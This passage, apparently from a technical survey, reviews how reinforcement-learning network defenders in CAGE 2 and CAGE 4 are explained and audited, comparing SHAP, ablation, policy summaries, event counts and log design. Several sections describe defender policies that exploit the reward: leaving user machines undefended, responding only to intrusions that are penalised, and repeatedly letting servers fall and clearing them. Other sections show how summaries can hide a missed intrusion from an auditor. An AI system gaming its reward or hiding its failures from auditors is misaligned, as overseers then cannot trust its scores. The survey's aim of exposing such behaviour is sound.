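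Better identification improved the defence only modestly. With SR as the B-line specialist, replacing the learned controller with the bandit reduced the average loss from 21.21 points to 17.56 against Meander and from 13.14 to 13.00 against B-line. The new specialists had already reduced the loss against Meander from 47.60 to 21.21. When the learned controller guessed on every turn of a 100-turn episode, it identified Meander correctly only 42.9% of the time, so a defender can apparently misidentify its attacker on most turns and still defend fairly well.

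The graphs also required a "privileged view" of the attacker's real actions, which an operator never sees, and they cover only two scripts. A new attacker could scan two hosts and then head straight for the operational server. The rule would label this attacker Meander and keep that label, because the rule runs only once per episode. The bandit would have no experience of this sequence, so its choice would be a guess. The 100% figure shows that two known scripts are easy to tell apart, but it is little evidence of how either controller would handle a human intruder.

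### Removing inputs from a trained defender

The ablations removed one group of inputs at a time and measured the reward over whole episodes. The three groups were the attacker's access to each host, whether the attacker had scanned it, and whether the defender's previous action had succeeded. The table gives the average reward where the paper reports one and otherwise describes the result.

| Sub-agent and attacker | All inputs | Without access | Without scans | Without previous action |
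|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meander specialist, Meander | −17.71 | −781.23 | −44.70 | not an input |
| AK, B-line | −14.43 | large fall | small fall in most episodes | −30.42 |
| SR, B-line | −12.95 | large fall | large fall | −40.6 |

A loss of 781 points means that the defence collapsed. Under the CAGE 2 reward, even a defender that has lost every host and uses Restore every turn loses less than 6 points a turn, as long as the attacker does not disrupt the operational server. To lose 781 points in 100 turns, a defender must let the attacker disrupt that server on at least 20 of them. With all its inputs, the same defender lost fewer than 18 points in total, so the attacker must rarely have disrupted the server.

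AK and SR faced the same attacker and received much the same information in different formats, yet removing the scans hurt SR much more. The importance of an input therefore depends on the particular trained network as well as the task, so a security team should repeat the analysis after retraining its defender.

Foley and colleagues do not state what value replaced the removed inputs, and what the test shows depends on it. If they set the access bits to the pattern for "no access", the defender received a false report every turn that the whole network was clean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing" it, and a false report is closer to spoofing. The test would then show what happens when a sensor wrongly reports a clean network. The defender might respond differently to a sensor that stops reporting.

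Like SHAP, either kind of removal can create impossible inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) warns that a network's random initial weights can then influence the importance scores. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes a related objection that, unless researchers retrain the model, they cannot tell whether it did worse because it lost useful information or because the altered inputs were unfamiliar.

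The paper's results allow a rough separation of these two effects for the "previous action" bit. An older B-line defender from the same team also used PPO with curiosity but never had that bit, and it lost an average of 16.80 points. AK lost 14.43 with the bit and 30.42 after it was removed. The defender trained without the bit therefore lost only about 2 points more than AK, while removing the bit after training increased AK's loss by about 16. The comparison is approximate because the two defenders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the added loss came from AK's reliance on a bit that a retrained defender could largely do without.

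### Why SHAP and ablation can disagree

SHAP then provided a further check on the three groups. In all three plots, attacker access ranks first and scans second. Previous action ranks last for AK and SR, the two sub-agents that use it. Yet removing it doubled AK's average loss and tripled SR's.

There is no contradiction, because the two methods measure different quantities. SHAP measures how much an input changes one output of the policy on one turn, and a ranking combines many turns. The ablation measures the reward lost over an episode. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives that loss as

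J(π) − J(π′) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ′) ) ]

π is the original policy, and π′ is the same policy with the input removed. V and Q are the value functions of the original policy, and t is the turn number, starting from zero. The states sₜ and actions aₜ′ come from running π′. Each term is the expected loss in return from one changed action, so one very harmful change can outweigh many harmless ones. Mistakes also affect later turns, because they lead the defender into states it would otherwise have avoided.

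Suppose that access changes an action's score by 5 on each of 100 turns, while the success bit changes it by 5 on only one. Their average SHAP values are then 5 and 0.05. On that one turn, however, the bit shows that Remove has failed on the operational server. Without the bit, the defender moves on, and the attacker disrupts the server for two turns before the defender responds. This adds 20 points to the loss, which would raise it from a typical 13 to 33.

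Conversely, an input that only affects which of two equally good decoys the defender chooses may have a high SHAP value on every turn, but removing it would reduce the defender's performance by almost nothing.

A ranking by average SHAP value is therefore a poor guide to which sensors a security team must keep working. Agreement between the two methods is also not strong evidence that the SHAP values are right. The usual deletion test, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes it, measures the change in the model's output, while Foley and colleagues measured the change in reward.

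A more basic problem with the SHAP plots is that it is unclear which output they describe. Foley and colleagues label the horizontal axis only "impact on model output", and for the Meander specialist it reaches about 100 in either direction. The output cannot be an action's probability, since no input could change a probability by more than 1. The caption mentions reward, which suggests an estimate of the return, but the range would also fit the number of the chosen action, from 0 to 144. Beechey and colleagues' objections rule out using either one to explain the defender's choice.

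A fall in reward can also mislead. Rice and colleagues give an example from CAGE 4, where a Restore takes five turns. If a defender orders another action from an agent that is still busy, the simulator discards the order but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. H-MARL, a published defender, normally checks whether its agents are busy. Switching off that check lowered its reward by 145.98 points per episode, more than its usual total loss, although the actions carried out on the network stayed the same. The entire drop came from penalties for discarded orders, but the score alone would suggest that the check was vital to the defence. Researchers who run ablations should report intrusions and disruptions alongside the reward.

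### Does attention to access show that the agent is defending?

Foley and colleagues conclude from the importance of attacker access that their agents know they need to remove attackers from hosts. The plots are evidence against a bad policy that ignores the attacker and earns its reward in some unrelated way. But many other policies, including several that exploit the reward, depend on the access bits just as much.

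One such policy protects the servers and leaves the user machines undefended, since losing them incurs little penalty. It must use the access bits to detect when a server needs attention.

Another takes advantage of the bug that Emerson and colleagues found, in which only some exploits reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised host. The observation does not identify the exploit, but knowing the host often narrows down which one was used. In Emerson and colleagues' list, the attacker can enter one enterprise server and all four operational machines only by guessing passwords over SSH, a remote login service, while some user machines are open to several other exploits. A policy could learn which intrusions go unpunished and respond only to the rest.

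A policy could also repeatedly let the attacker take the same server and then clear it. Bates and colleagues found such repeated enterprise intrusions under the standard reward. This policy would probably use the access bits more than a policy that kept the attacker out.

All of these policies could put access at the top of a SHAP ranking and would perform badly without it, so neither SHAP nor ablation can distinguish them from sound defence. A three-line script that restores every host marked as compromised would give the same ranking, so a policy does not need awareness to produce it.

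The plots also combine all the hosts, which hides important differences between them. Separate results for each host and action would be more useful. For example, if access to a user machine barely affected the score for restoring it, a developer would have good reason to suspect that the defender had abandoned the user subnet.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticised similar reasoning about agents that play Atari games. Researchers often drew unfalsifiable conclusions from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing each hypothesis by changing the game.

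CybORG allows the same approach. If the defender aims to remove intruders, it should use Remove or Restore on a different server when the intruder is moved there. It should also respond the same way when the intruder enters through an exploit that carries no penalty. Recorded behaviour offers another check. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tracked events in CAGE 2 episodes and found that certain important actions were 40% to 99% ineffective.

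### A defender for vehicle networks

*Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (Shah, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to Q-BIRD, a defender that protects simulated cars that exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. The attacker has four hidden modes (benign, probing, attacking and evading) and adapts to the defence. On each of 200 steps, the defender chooses to monitor, raise an alert, slow traffic down or isolate the suspect. The defence is sequential because each action affects what the attacker does next.

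Q-BIRD's policy receives eight traffic measurements and four probabilities, one for each attacker mode. The probabilities form a belief, which the system updates at every step using mathematics from quantum theory, run on ordinary computers. Because the belief summarises earlier evidence, an attribution can reflect some of the history that a single CAGE 2 observation lacks. An explanation such as "it isolated the car because it gave an attack a high probability" is also easier for an operator to check than a list of bits.

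The study explained decisions in 80 test cases. SHAP attributed the largest contributions to the belief inputs. LIME linked a belief that probing was under way to alerts and slower traffic, and showed that isolation needed support from both the belief and the traffic measurements. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network to estimate which inputs shape its internal activity. By this measure, belief and traffic inputs had about equal influence in Q-BIRD, while belief had about half the influence of traffic in a similar defender with a conventional Bayesian belief.

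Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses do not prove causality. They have stronger evidence that beliefs are useful, because they trained separate defenders with and without them. Average damage was 52.0 for a PPO defender without a belief, 36.0 with a Bayesian belief and 28.0 for Q-BIRD. This comparison avoids giving a defender unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot show how much any one decision by Q-BIRD depended on its belief.

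Several of the paper's interpretations go too far. The paper argues that the policy responds to uncertainty by degrees because the SHAP values change smoothly with the belief. But these values explain the raw action scores, and smoothly changing scores can still produce an all-or-nothing choice, since a gap of only 10 between two scores makes one action about 22,000 times as likely as the other. One contribution is printed as −252,899, which is far larger in magnitude than 10 even if the comma is a decimal point.

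They also say that steadier LIME weights directly explain why Q-BIRD's damage varied less between episodes, but they did not test that link. They report the drop in variance inconsistently, as 12.0 to 6.0 in the results and 37.054 to 3.636 in the discussion.

Impossible inputs are a problem here too. The four probabilities must add up to one, but Kernel SHAP can test the policy on an input that combines a 90% belief in an attack with an 80% belief in harmless traffic.

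An auditor would also want to know whether the belief was correct. If Q-BIRD isolates a harmless car because of a mistaken belief in an attack, SHAP highlights that belief just as it would for a justified isolation. The paper reports that Q-BIRD took intrusive action in 3% of harmless states, but does not compare explanations of those mistakes with those of correct decisions.

The published cost table allows a more direct check. It assigns a cost of 0.20 to isolation and 8 points of damage to monitoring an active attack. If traffic is either harmless or an attack, isolation has the lowest expected immediate cost once the probability of an attack exceeds 5%. An auditor could compare each decision with that threshold and ask whether the threshold is far too low for real roads. The calculation leaves out how the attacker adapts, but it reveals a questionable reward that the SHAP plots do not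 show.

### Intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning

Other studies apply SHAP to reinforcement learning in security but explain only classification. In *Post-Hoc Categorization Based on Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Larriva-Novo, Pérez Miguel and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. In each episode, the agent assigns one record to one of nine attack types, and its choice has no effect on the next record. They chose this design because the records had no order in time. They also removed all normal traffic, so their explanations show how the agent tells one type of attack from another but not how it tells an attack from normal traffic.

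One study calculated SHAP values for 5,000 records and turned some of them into ranges that a security team could use in filtering rules. For one type of attack, a warning sign was more than about 16 recent connections to the same service and address, which is concrete enough for an analyst to test. But the reinforcement learning agent was the weakest of the five models compared, with 70% accuracy against 82% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The study recommends XGBoost for the task, so there is little reason to explain the agent.

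*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) also uses UNSW-NB15. It applies SHAP to the Q-value of labelling traffic as an attack. The highest-ranked inputs on this dataset included flags for unusual network protocols, while those on a second dataset, CICIDS2017, were measures of traffic volume and speed. The paper simulates the system blocking malicious messages, but the SHAP analysis covers only the labelling of recorded traffic. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies SHAP to a detector, using a third dataset.

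The researchers read the protocol result as confirmation that their detector had learned to spot unusual combinations, but a cautious developer would treat it as a warning. An attacker who used ordinary web traffic would set off none of those flags, and a rare protocol may be common in attacks only because of how the dataset was built. Attribution is useful here because it shows developers a possible weakness before they deploy the detector on a real network.

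Finding the same weakness in a defender is harder. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) discusses using decision trees to reveal a model's reliance on unrealistic features. The researchers trained a tree to copy one of their network defenders, but the tree did not fully represent the defender's policy.

### What researchers can learn without participants

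None of these studies asked an operator or auditor to judge a decision. They can still show which inputs affect a policy, how much a sensor failure might reduce performance and whether a detector relies on suspicious features, but these questions matter mostly to developers.

Foley and colleagues say their work confirms that explanation can improve defenders and help people build them. The support for this comes from the attacker graphs, which they used to design better controllers. They ran SHAP and the ablations after training and report no change to the defender as a result.

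Researchers could learn more by planting faults in defenders. They could train one defender normally and another to ignore intrusions on a particular server, then produce the same plots for both. If the plots looked alike, no auditor could find the fault by reading them, and no user study would be needed to show this. If the plots differed, the researchers would still need to test whether an operator with a minute to decide would notice the difference.

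## Policy summaries and audits of recorded behaviour

An attribution explains only one of a defender's many decisions. The official CAGE 2 evaluation runs each entry for 9,000 episodes, or 540,000 turns. Nobody can read a record that long, so developers and auditors need a policy summary, a short account of how an agent behaves across many situations.

A summary can replay a few selected stretches of play, or group similar behaviour and show one example from each group. It can also graph the states the agent passes through, or count events such as intrusions and Restore actions. All of these methods leave out most of the record, so an auditor needs to know whether the omitted parts include the agent's mistakes.

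### Selecting episodes with HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over all the actions a, so a high score marks a state where the agent expects the worst action to earn much less reward than the best. Amir and Amir tested the method on agents that play Pac-Man, and the summaries helped people pick the better of two agents.

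The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps at most five clips:

1. At each step, it calculates I(s).
2. If it has fewer than five clips, or if the score is higher than the lowest score among them, it selects the state and drops the lowest-scoring clip if necessary.
3. It saves 40 steps around the selected state, ten of them afterwards, so that the viewer can see what led up to the decision and what followed.
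4. It then ignores new candidates for about 50 steps, which prevents overlapping clips.

A CAGE 2 episode lasts at most 100 turns, so a developer would have to shorten these intervals. With the original settings, a minor alert on turn 10 could start a clip and prevent the algorithm from selecting a much worse intrusion on turn 40. The five clips would cover 200 of the 5,000 simulated turns.

The clips could also show the same kind of crisis five times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new state has a higher score. This requires a measure of similarity, and counting the observation bits that differ would be a poor choice for CAGE 2, because an alert on a user machine and the same alert on the operational server would differ from a quiet network by the same number of bits.

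Amir and Amir warn that the gap may not make sense when there are many actions, since the agent would never consider the worst one. Suppose that 144 of the 145 CAGE 2 actions have a Q-value of −3 and one has a Q-value of −18. The gap is 15, although almost any action would do. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) instead subtract the average Q-value from the best one. Their score is 0.1 in this case, but 14.9 if one action has a Q-value of −3 and the other 144 have a Q-value of −18.

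### How a summary can hide a missed intrusion

Suppose that a defender's observation reports an intruder on server A in one episode and on server B in another. Both intrusions are equally dangerous, but the defender learned to respond only to the first, perhaps because attackers rarely reached server B during training. It estimates these Q-values:

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Restore, −3 | decoy on another host, −2.0 |
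| Worst action | Sleep, −18 | Restore, −3.1 |
| Gap | 15 | 1.1 |
| Defender's choice | Restore | decoy on another host |

The gap for server B is little more than the one-point penalty for a Restore, just as it would be on a quiet network. If five other states have gaps above 1.1, HIGHLIGHTS shows the defender rescuing server A and omits server B. An auditor would see a competent response to one intrusion and no sign that the defender had ignored another.

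The defender had evidence of the intruder on server B, so ignoring it was a bad decision. The summary leaves out this decision because the same faulty Q-values determine both the defender's choice and the importance score. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and they suggest combining the scores of several agents. This would help if another agent had learned that an intruder on server B is dangerous.

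A developer can also measure the gap by restarting the simulator from that state, trying different actions and running many episodes to the end for each one. This would give a gap of about 15 for server B as well. If the record includes the true state, an auditor can list every intrusion that lasted more than a few turns and look at what the defender did. Neither check depends on the defender's estimates.

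The state on server B is an example of what Huang and colleagues call a "false-negative" critical state, one that a person considers critical but the policy does not. One of their examples is a self-driving car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical. They expect the user to notice that red lights are missing from the list of critical states, which is plausible because most adults know driving well. An auditor watching five clips of a 13-host network would need a checklist of hosts and attack stages to notice that server B was missing.

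### Summaries of PPO defenders

Many network defenders learned by PPO, which produces action probabilities and usually an estimate of the value function V, but no Q-values. Huang and colleagues describe two substitutes. A developer can try each action for one turn in the simulator and estimate its Q-value from the reward r and the value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

In CAGE 2, this takes 145 trials per state, each repeated several times because outcomes are partly random. It also has the same blind spot as in the example above, because the gap stays small if V does not fall when an intruder stays on server B.

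The other substitute needs only the action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as the sign of a critical state, because it means the policy strongly prefers a few actions. Their training method rewards random behaviour wherever the choice of action makes little difference. Without that reward, a policy may give nearly all its probability to one action in every state, which would make every state look critical. Even with the reward, they found Q-values a more reliable sign, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways unrelated to the importance of the choice.

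*CARL* (2025), a training method for agents, treats high entropy rather than low as the sign of a critical state, on the grounds that a model is less certain when a decision matters. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) calls its measure "negative entropy" but gives the formula for ordinary entropy, which reverses the ranking.

Both rules can fail in network defence. A policy that almost always chooses Sleep on a quiet network has an entropy near zero, so the low-entropy rule could fill a summary with turns in which nothing happened. A policy that chooses evenly among eight kinds of decoy for one server has an entropy of 2.1, and the high-entropy rule might select that turn even if the decoys were equally good. A developer who has to use entropy should first compare it with measured returns on a sample of states.

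### Clusters and graphs

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) summarises an episode by turning it into short sentences and grouping them. Templates generate sentences such as "The door is open", and a language model converts each one into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and marks any leftover sentences as noise. The summary lists, in chronological order, a typical sentence from each group and any others in the group that differ enough from it.

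CODEX takes every line of its summary from the original sentences, so the summarising step cannot introduce new events. It reduced 145 sentences to 11 in one episode of MiniGrid, a simple maze game, and 530 to 15 in an episode of the strategy game StarCraft II.

This method can miss rare events. When each StarCraft II cluster needed at least 20 sentences, CODEX marked the sentences about units forming and leaving groups as noise. They reappeared when Mathes and colleagues lowered the minimum to 10. If an attacker disrupted the operational server on two turns of a CAGE 2 episode, the two sentences would be too few to form a cluster at either setting, and would probably end up as noise or inside a larger cluster. A security team should therefore list the most serious events separately, however rare.

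Mathes and colleagues judged CODEX's clusters by how compact and well separated they were. They relied on their own inspection to judge the summaries, because no reference summaries existed. A high cluster score does not mean that a summary kept the events that matter. They also did not test CODEX on network defence.

A state graph keeps more of the sequence. It might class each host as clean, scanned, compromised with user access or compromised with administrator access, and use arrows to show how often each action moves the host from one state to another. If a server's graph shows that the defender restores it on 80% of the turns that start with user access, an auditor can focus on the other 20%.

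The graph stays readable because it merges situations, so a server that the attacker entered one turn ago shares a node with one that the defender has neglected for twenty turns. Separate graphs for each host also hide trade-offs, such as leaving a user machine infected to save a server, but a single graph for 12 hosts with four states each could have almost 17 million nodes.

### Counting what two CAGE 2 defenders did

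Event counts can show behaviour that is not visible in the total reward. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated attackers, gives the example of an agent that raises its reward by repeating low-value connections without advancing the attack.

The most detailed counts for defenders come from Claypoole and colleagues, who analysed two open-source CAGE 2 entries, the first-placed Cardiffuni and the third-placed Mindrake. The official script logged what each side did but not the state of the network, so its logs could not show whether an action had worked. Claypoole and colleagues therefore also recorded the simulator's table of true states before each defender action.

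They made the record readable by splitting the state of the network into separate states for 12 hosts and grouping actions by type. They could then compare a host's state before and after each action on it. This let them tell whether the attacker or the defender had caused a change, unless both had acted on the same host in the same turn.

Both defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two turns of the exploit, but intrusions can be short on average and still be numerous. In the second half of most plotted episodes, the attacker repeatedly exploited a host and the defender immediately restored it. An auditor should therefore check the number of intrusions as well as their length.

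Remove was the least effective action. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a host with user-level access, the only kind of access Remove can clear. More than 99% of its Removes achieved nothing. The researchers call this "especially devastating" for Cardiffuni, yet Cardiffuni won the challenge. It typically used Remove when it had no exploit to respond to. A useless Remove carries no penalty in CAGE 2, but on a real network it might interrupt legitimate work.

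The study's range for ineffective actions is 40% to 99%, and the lower end appears to describe the attackers. About 40% of the attackers' service scans targeted hosts they had already scanned, and 40–45% of their attempts to gain administrator access targeted hosts where they already had it.

About 65–70% of Restores were used on hosts where the attacker had only user access. Remove would have cleared these hosts without the one-point penalty. Some of these Restores may still have been reasonable decisions, because the study compared them with the true state rather than with what the defender had observed.

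About one successful exploit in four or five gave the attacker administrator access immediately. If the defender could not tell which kind of access the attacker had, Remove would fail 20–25% of the time. Each failure on a server would lose the defender about two points, one for the turn with the intruder still in control and one for the Restore that followed. Trying Remove first would therefore lose roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points on average, compared with one point for restoring immediately. An auditor might conclude that restoring immediately makes sense only if an extra turn would give the attacker a real chance of reaching the operational server.

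The counts also showed that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker administrator access directly, though this often led to more exploits that gave user access. A summary that counted only successful intrusions would leave out this benefit.

### Replaying episodes in CybORGView

An auditor can use counts to find a suspicious episode, but needs to see the turn itself to judge the decision. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web interface for inspecting individual turns. The interface trains PPO and deep Q-learning defenders in CAGE 2 and stores both sides' actions, the reward, the defender's view of the network and the true state at every turn.

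One page plots the reward for each episode, the sequence of the defender's actions and how often the defender used each action. The frequency chart can show that a defender has settled on a single action, but it does not show the order of actions, so a defender that restores servers after intrusions could produce the same chart as one that restores them at random.

The turn-by-turn view is more useful to an auditor. It shows two diagrams of the network, one of what the defender perceived and one of the true state. If an intruder appears only in the true state, the defender had no current evidence of it. If the intruder appears in both and the defender placed a decoy elsewhere, the defender may have made a bad decision.

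CybORGView works only after training, and it does not let users inspect the policy's internal workings. Tholl and colleagues argue that it will speed up development and increase confidence in defenders, but they report no user study of either effect and do not test whether people find bad decisions faster with it.

### Orders that never ran in CAGE 4

Every action in CAGE 2 finishes within a turn, but in CAGE 4 Restore takes five turns, Remove takes three, and Analyse or a decoy takes two. In an audit of the challenge published in November 2026, Rice and colleagues found that this change can make ordinary event counts misleading.

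As the earlier H-MARL example showed, the simulator drops an order sent to a busy agent but still applies the penalty if the order was a Restore. It gives no error message and logs a Sleep instead. The maintainers say dropping the order is intended, but the observation described in the challenge's documentation does not show whether an agent is busy.

The two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, have their own code to check whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, the number of Restores it ordered rose from about 77 to 181 per episode, and its average loss rose from 187 to 287 points. About 103 of the 181 Restores went to busy agents and never ran. The number carried out therefore hardly changed, although a count of orders would suggest that the defender had become far more disruptive.

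Counts of executed actions can also mislead by including actions the agent did not choose. Rice and colleagues note that a comparison published by Castro and colleagues attributes Sleep actions to KEEP, which cannot choose Sleep. The counts probably came from the simulator's log, which records a Sleep whenever an agent is busy.

Scores also depend on the penalty for Restores, which the challenge's reward tables do not list. It accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. H-MARL scores about 51 points better than KEEP, and 40 of those points come from ordering fewer Restores, so explaining its lead only by how well it stops intruders would miss most of the difference.

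### A scripted supervisor

Rice and colleagues built their recording system to study what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. In the audit, however, the supervisor was a script that read the true state of the network and ordered a Restore when it found an intruder, but it waited at least 32 turns between orders to the same agent.

They compared sending the order immediately with consulting the script only when the agent was idle. Against a more damaging attacker that they designed, the results were:

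| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out, sent immediately | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out, sent only to idle agents | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra damage recovered, sent immediately | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra damage recovered, sent only to idle agents | 67.3% | 58.7% |

"Extra damage" is the loss this attacker causes beyond what the standard attacker causes. Rice and colleagues first concluded from the immediate orders that H-MARL's design was much harder to direct than KEEP's. Most of the difference disappeared when they waited for agents to become idle, because H-MARL's agents were busy 53% of the time and KEEP's were busy 38% of the time.

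The supervisor had less to fix against the standard attacker. Sending orders immediately lowered KEEP's score by 12.8 points compared with no supervisor, while waiting for idle agents raised it by 12.5. Neither effect is clearly different from zero, but the 25-point difference between them is. Researchers who ignored busy agents in an experiment on human oversight could therefore conclude that supervision is useless when the supervisor's orders had never run.

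The audit does not estimate how well a person would do. It used a script with access to the true state, whereas an operator would have to interpret alerts and might get tired or accept the defender's choice out of habit. An operator who clicked Restore and saw no error might also assume the order had worked and turn to another problem.

### Judging whether a Restore was right

As described earlier, 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct when judged against the true state, and 71.6% when judged against the evidence. Both figures also depend on the timing and definitions used.

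Under the true-state test, a Restore counts as correct if an intruder was on the host on the turn before the Restore finished. That turn comes three turns after the defender ordered it, so an order to wipe a clean server counts as correct if an attacker breaks in on the turn after the order. An auditor judging the decision should use the state at the time of the order.

A small timing error can make the result meaningless. Rice and colleagues first used the state recorded after each Restore had finished. By then the Restore had removed the intruder, so every successful Restore counted as wrong, and KEEP's precision appeared to be below 1%. They corrected and reported the error.

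At any given moment, intruders held 18.9% of the hosts that the defender could restore, which is the precision that random choices would achieve. KEEP's Restores were more than twice as accurate, but its Removes were correct 24.1% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The evidence test has a different weakness. Under this test, a host counts as suspect from its first alert until the defender cleans it. A defender that is slow to clean hosts therefore has more suspects, and almost any Restore it makes will count as justified. In related runs against the standard attacker, 38% of hosts were suspect at a typical moment, but these included only about half of the compromised hosts.

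An auditor can apply a stricter test by weighing the evidence against the penalty for using Restore. Suppose a suspect host has a 28.5% chance of containing an intruder, as in those runs, and the defender loses one point for each turn an intruder stays on a server. Restore, which carries a one-point penalty, then has a positive expected benefit only if the intruder would otherwise stay for at least four turns. The auditor should also ask whether Remove or a closer inspection would have been enough.

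Precision alone does not show which defender is better. Rice and colleagues ran their script without any minimum wait between orders, letting KEEP act only when no host was compromised. Judged by the true state, 65.2% of the Restores carried out in these runs were correct. When the script sent its orders immediately, it scored 333 points below KEEP, mostly because of penalties for dropped Restores. When it sent orders only to idle agents, exactly the same actions took place on the network, but it scored about the same as KEEP.

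Papers often report precision without stating what counts as correct. Rice and colleagues note that the paper on ACDZero, another CAGE 4 defender, does this when it gives a precision of 61% for KEEP. That figure lies between Rice and colleagues' own two results, but it cannot be compared with either without the missing definition.

### What an auditor needs in the log

An auditor needs four items for every turn: the action the defender requested, the action the system carried out, the observation and the true state. The cases below all concern one server, and if any of the four items were missing, an auditor could not tell some of the cases apart.

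| Requested | Carried out | Observation | True state | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | Restore | strong alert | intruder | sound decision |
| Restore | Restore | strong alert | clean | reasonable response to a false alarm |
| Restore | Restore | no alert | intruder | unsupported decision that happened to help |
| Restore | Sleep | strong alert | intruder | sound decision that never took effect |
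| Sleep | Sleep | strong alert | intruder | probable bad decision |
| Sleep | Sleep | no alert | intruder | missed by the sensors |

The official CAGE 4 log omits the requested action and the true state, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether a defender ignored an intruder or requested a Restore that the simulator dropped. A defender that ignored the intruder may need retraining, while one whose Restore was dropped needs a check for busy agents.

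If the four items are stored in separate files, the auditor needs to be able to match them turn by turn. The log should state whether each observation and true state comes from before or after the action, since that was the source of Rice and colleagues' scoring error. It should also contain earlier observations, because an alert may justify a Restore ten turns later. If the policy draws its actions at random, the action probabilities would show whether a strange action was the defender's usual choice or a rare draw.

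Even Rice and colleagues' recordings are rarely complete. Those of KEEP on its own include the observations and the true state, and the later ones also include the action the policy requested. Those with the scripted supervisor include only the number of compromised hosts, not their names or the observations. An auditor could use these counts to compare total damage, but not to judge most individual decisions.

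A live network has no record of each machine's true state. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from disk images, memory and network traffic, often days later, and some cases will remain uncertain. A Restore wipes the machine, so a security team that wants to know whether its defender restores healthy servers has to copy the disk and memory before each Restore.

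## Explanations tested by changing or monitoring training

Besides removing inputs, researchers can test an explanation by using it in training. If a method correctly identifies the most important turns in an episode, extra training on those turns should improve the defender more than extra training on random turns. This held for the winning CAGE 2 defender. Researchers have also monitored agents during training to catch problems before the return falls, but the main study of this in network security trained attackers, not defenders.

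### How StateMask finds critical steps

In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) look for critical steps, where an agent's choice strongly affects the final return. They replace the agent's action with a random one and see whether the result changes. In the video game Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball can move its paddle at random for a few steps without affecting the result, but a random move when the ball comes back will probably lose the point.

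Testing every step separately would take a huge number of simulated games. StateMask instead trains a second neural network, called the mask, to decide which actions to replace. The agent itself does not change. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action as usual.
2. The mask receives the same state and outputs a number m, which is 0 or 1.
3. If m is 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If m is 1, a random action replaces it.
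4. The simulator moves to the next state and returns a reward, which the mask learns from.

The mask tries to replace many actions without changing the return. If J(π) is the agent's normal return and J(π′) is its return with the replacements, training minimises

| J(π) − J(π′) |

while requiring the mask to replace at least a set share of the actions. Without that requirement, the mask could reach a perfect score by never replacing anything. After training, the importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone. Across ten games, the replacements changed the return by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at most.

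### The simplified reward in RICE

The absolute value makes training awkward, because the mask has to raise the return when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, avoid this by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own choice. Replacements then cannot raise the return, so keeping it close to normal means keeping it as high as possible. The mask can learn this by ordinary PPO with the reward

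R′ = R + αm

Here R is the usual reward, m is 1 when a random action replaces the agent's, and α is a small bonus. Replacing an action is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected return by less than α. This change cut the mask's training time by 16.8% on average. For CAGE 2, training on 10 million steps took about 18 hours instead of 22.

For CAGE 2, the paper gives the bonus α as 0.01 in one place and 0.0001 in another. If random actions are drawn evenly from all 145, about 9% of them are Restores, so even on a quiet turn a replacement loses about 0.09 points on average, which is more than either value of α. A perfectly trained mask would therefore leave almost every action alone and rate almost every step as critical. Any useful ranking has to come from differences in probability that remain because training is imperfect.

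A more serious problem is that the assumption about random actions can fail when the defender makes a bad decision. Suppose an intruder controls a server, restoring it would lead to a return of −3, and each of the other 144 actions would lead to −18. If the defender restores the server, a random replacement would lose about 15 points on average, so the step counts as critical. If the defender places a useless decoy instead, a random action is slightly better on average because it has a 1 in 145 chance of restoring the server. The mask therefore receives a bonus for replacing the decoy, and the step counts as unimportant.

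An auditor with a list of critical steps would see the rescue but not the missed intrusion. HIGHLIGHTS can omit the same mistake because it relies on the defender's own faulty Q-values. The mask is trained on actual returns in the simulator, but it compares the defender's action only with random ones, almost all of which would also have missed the intrusion.

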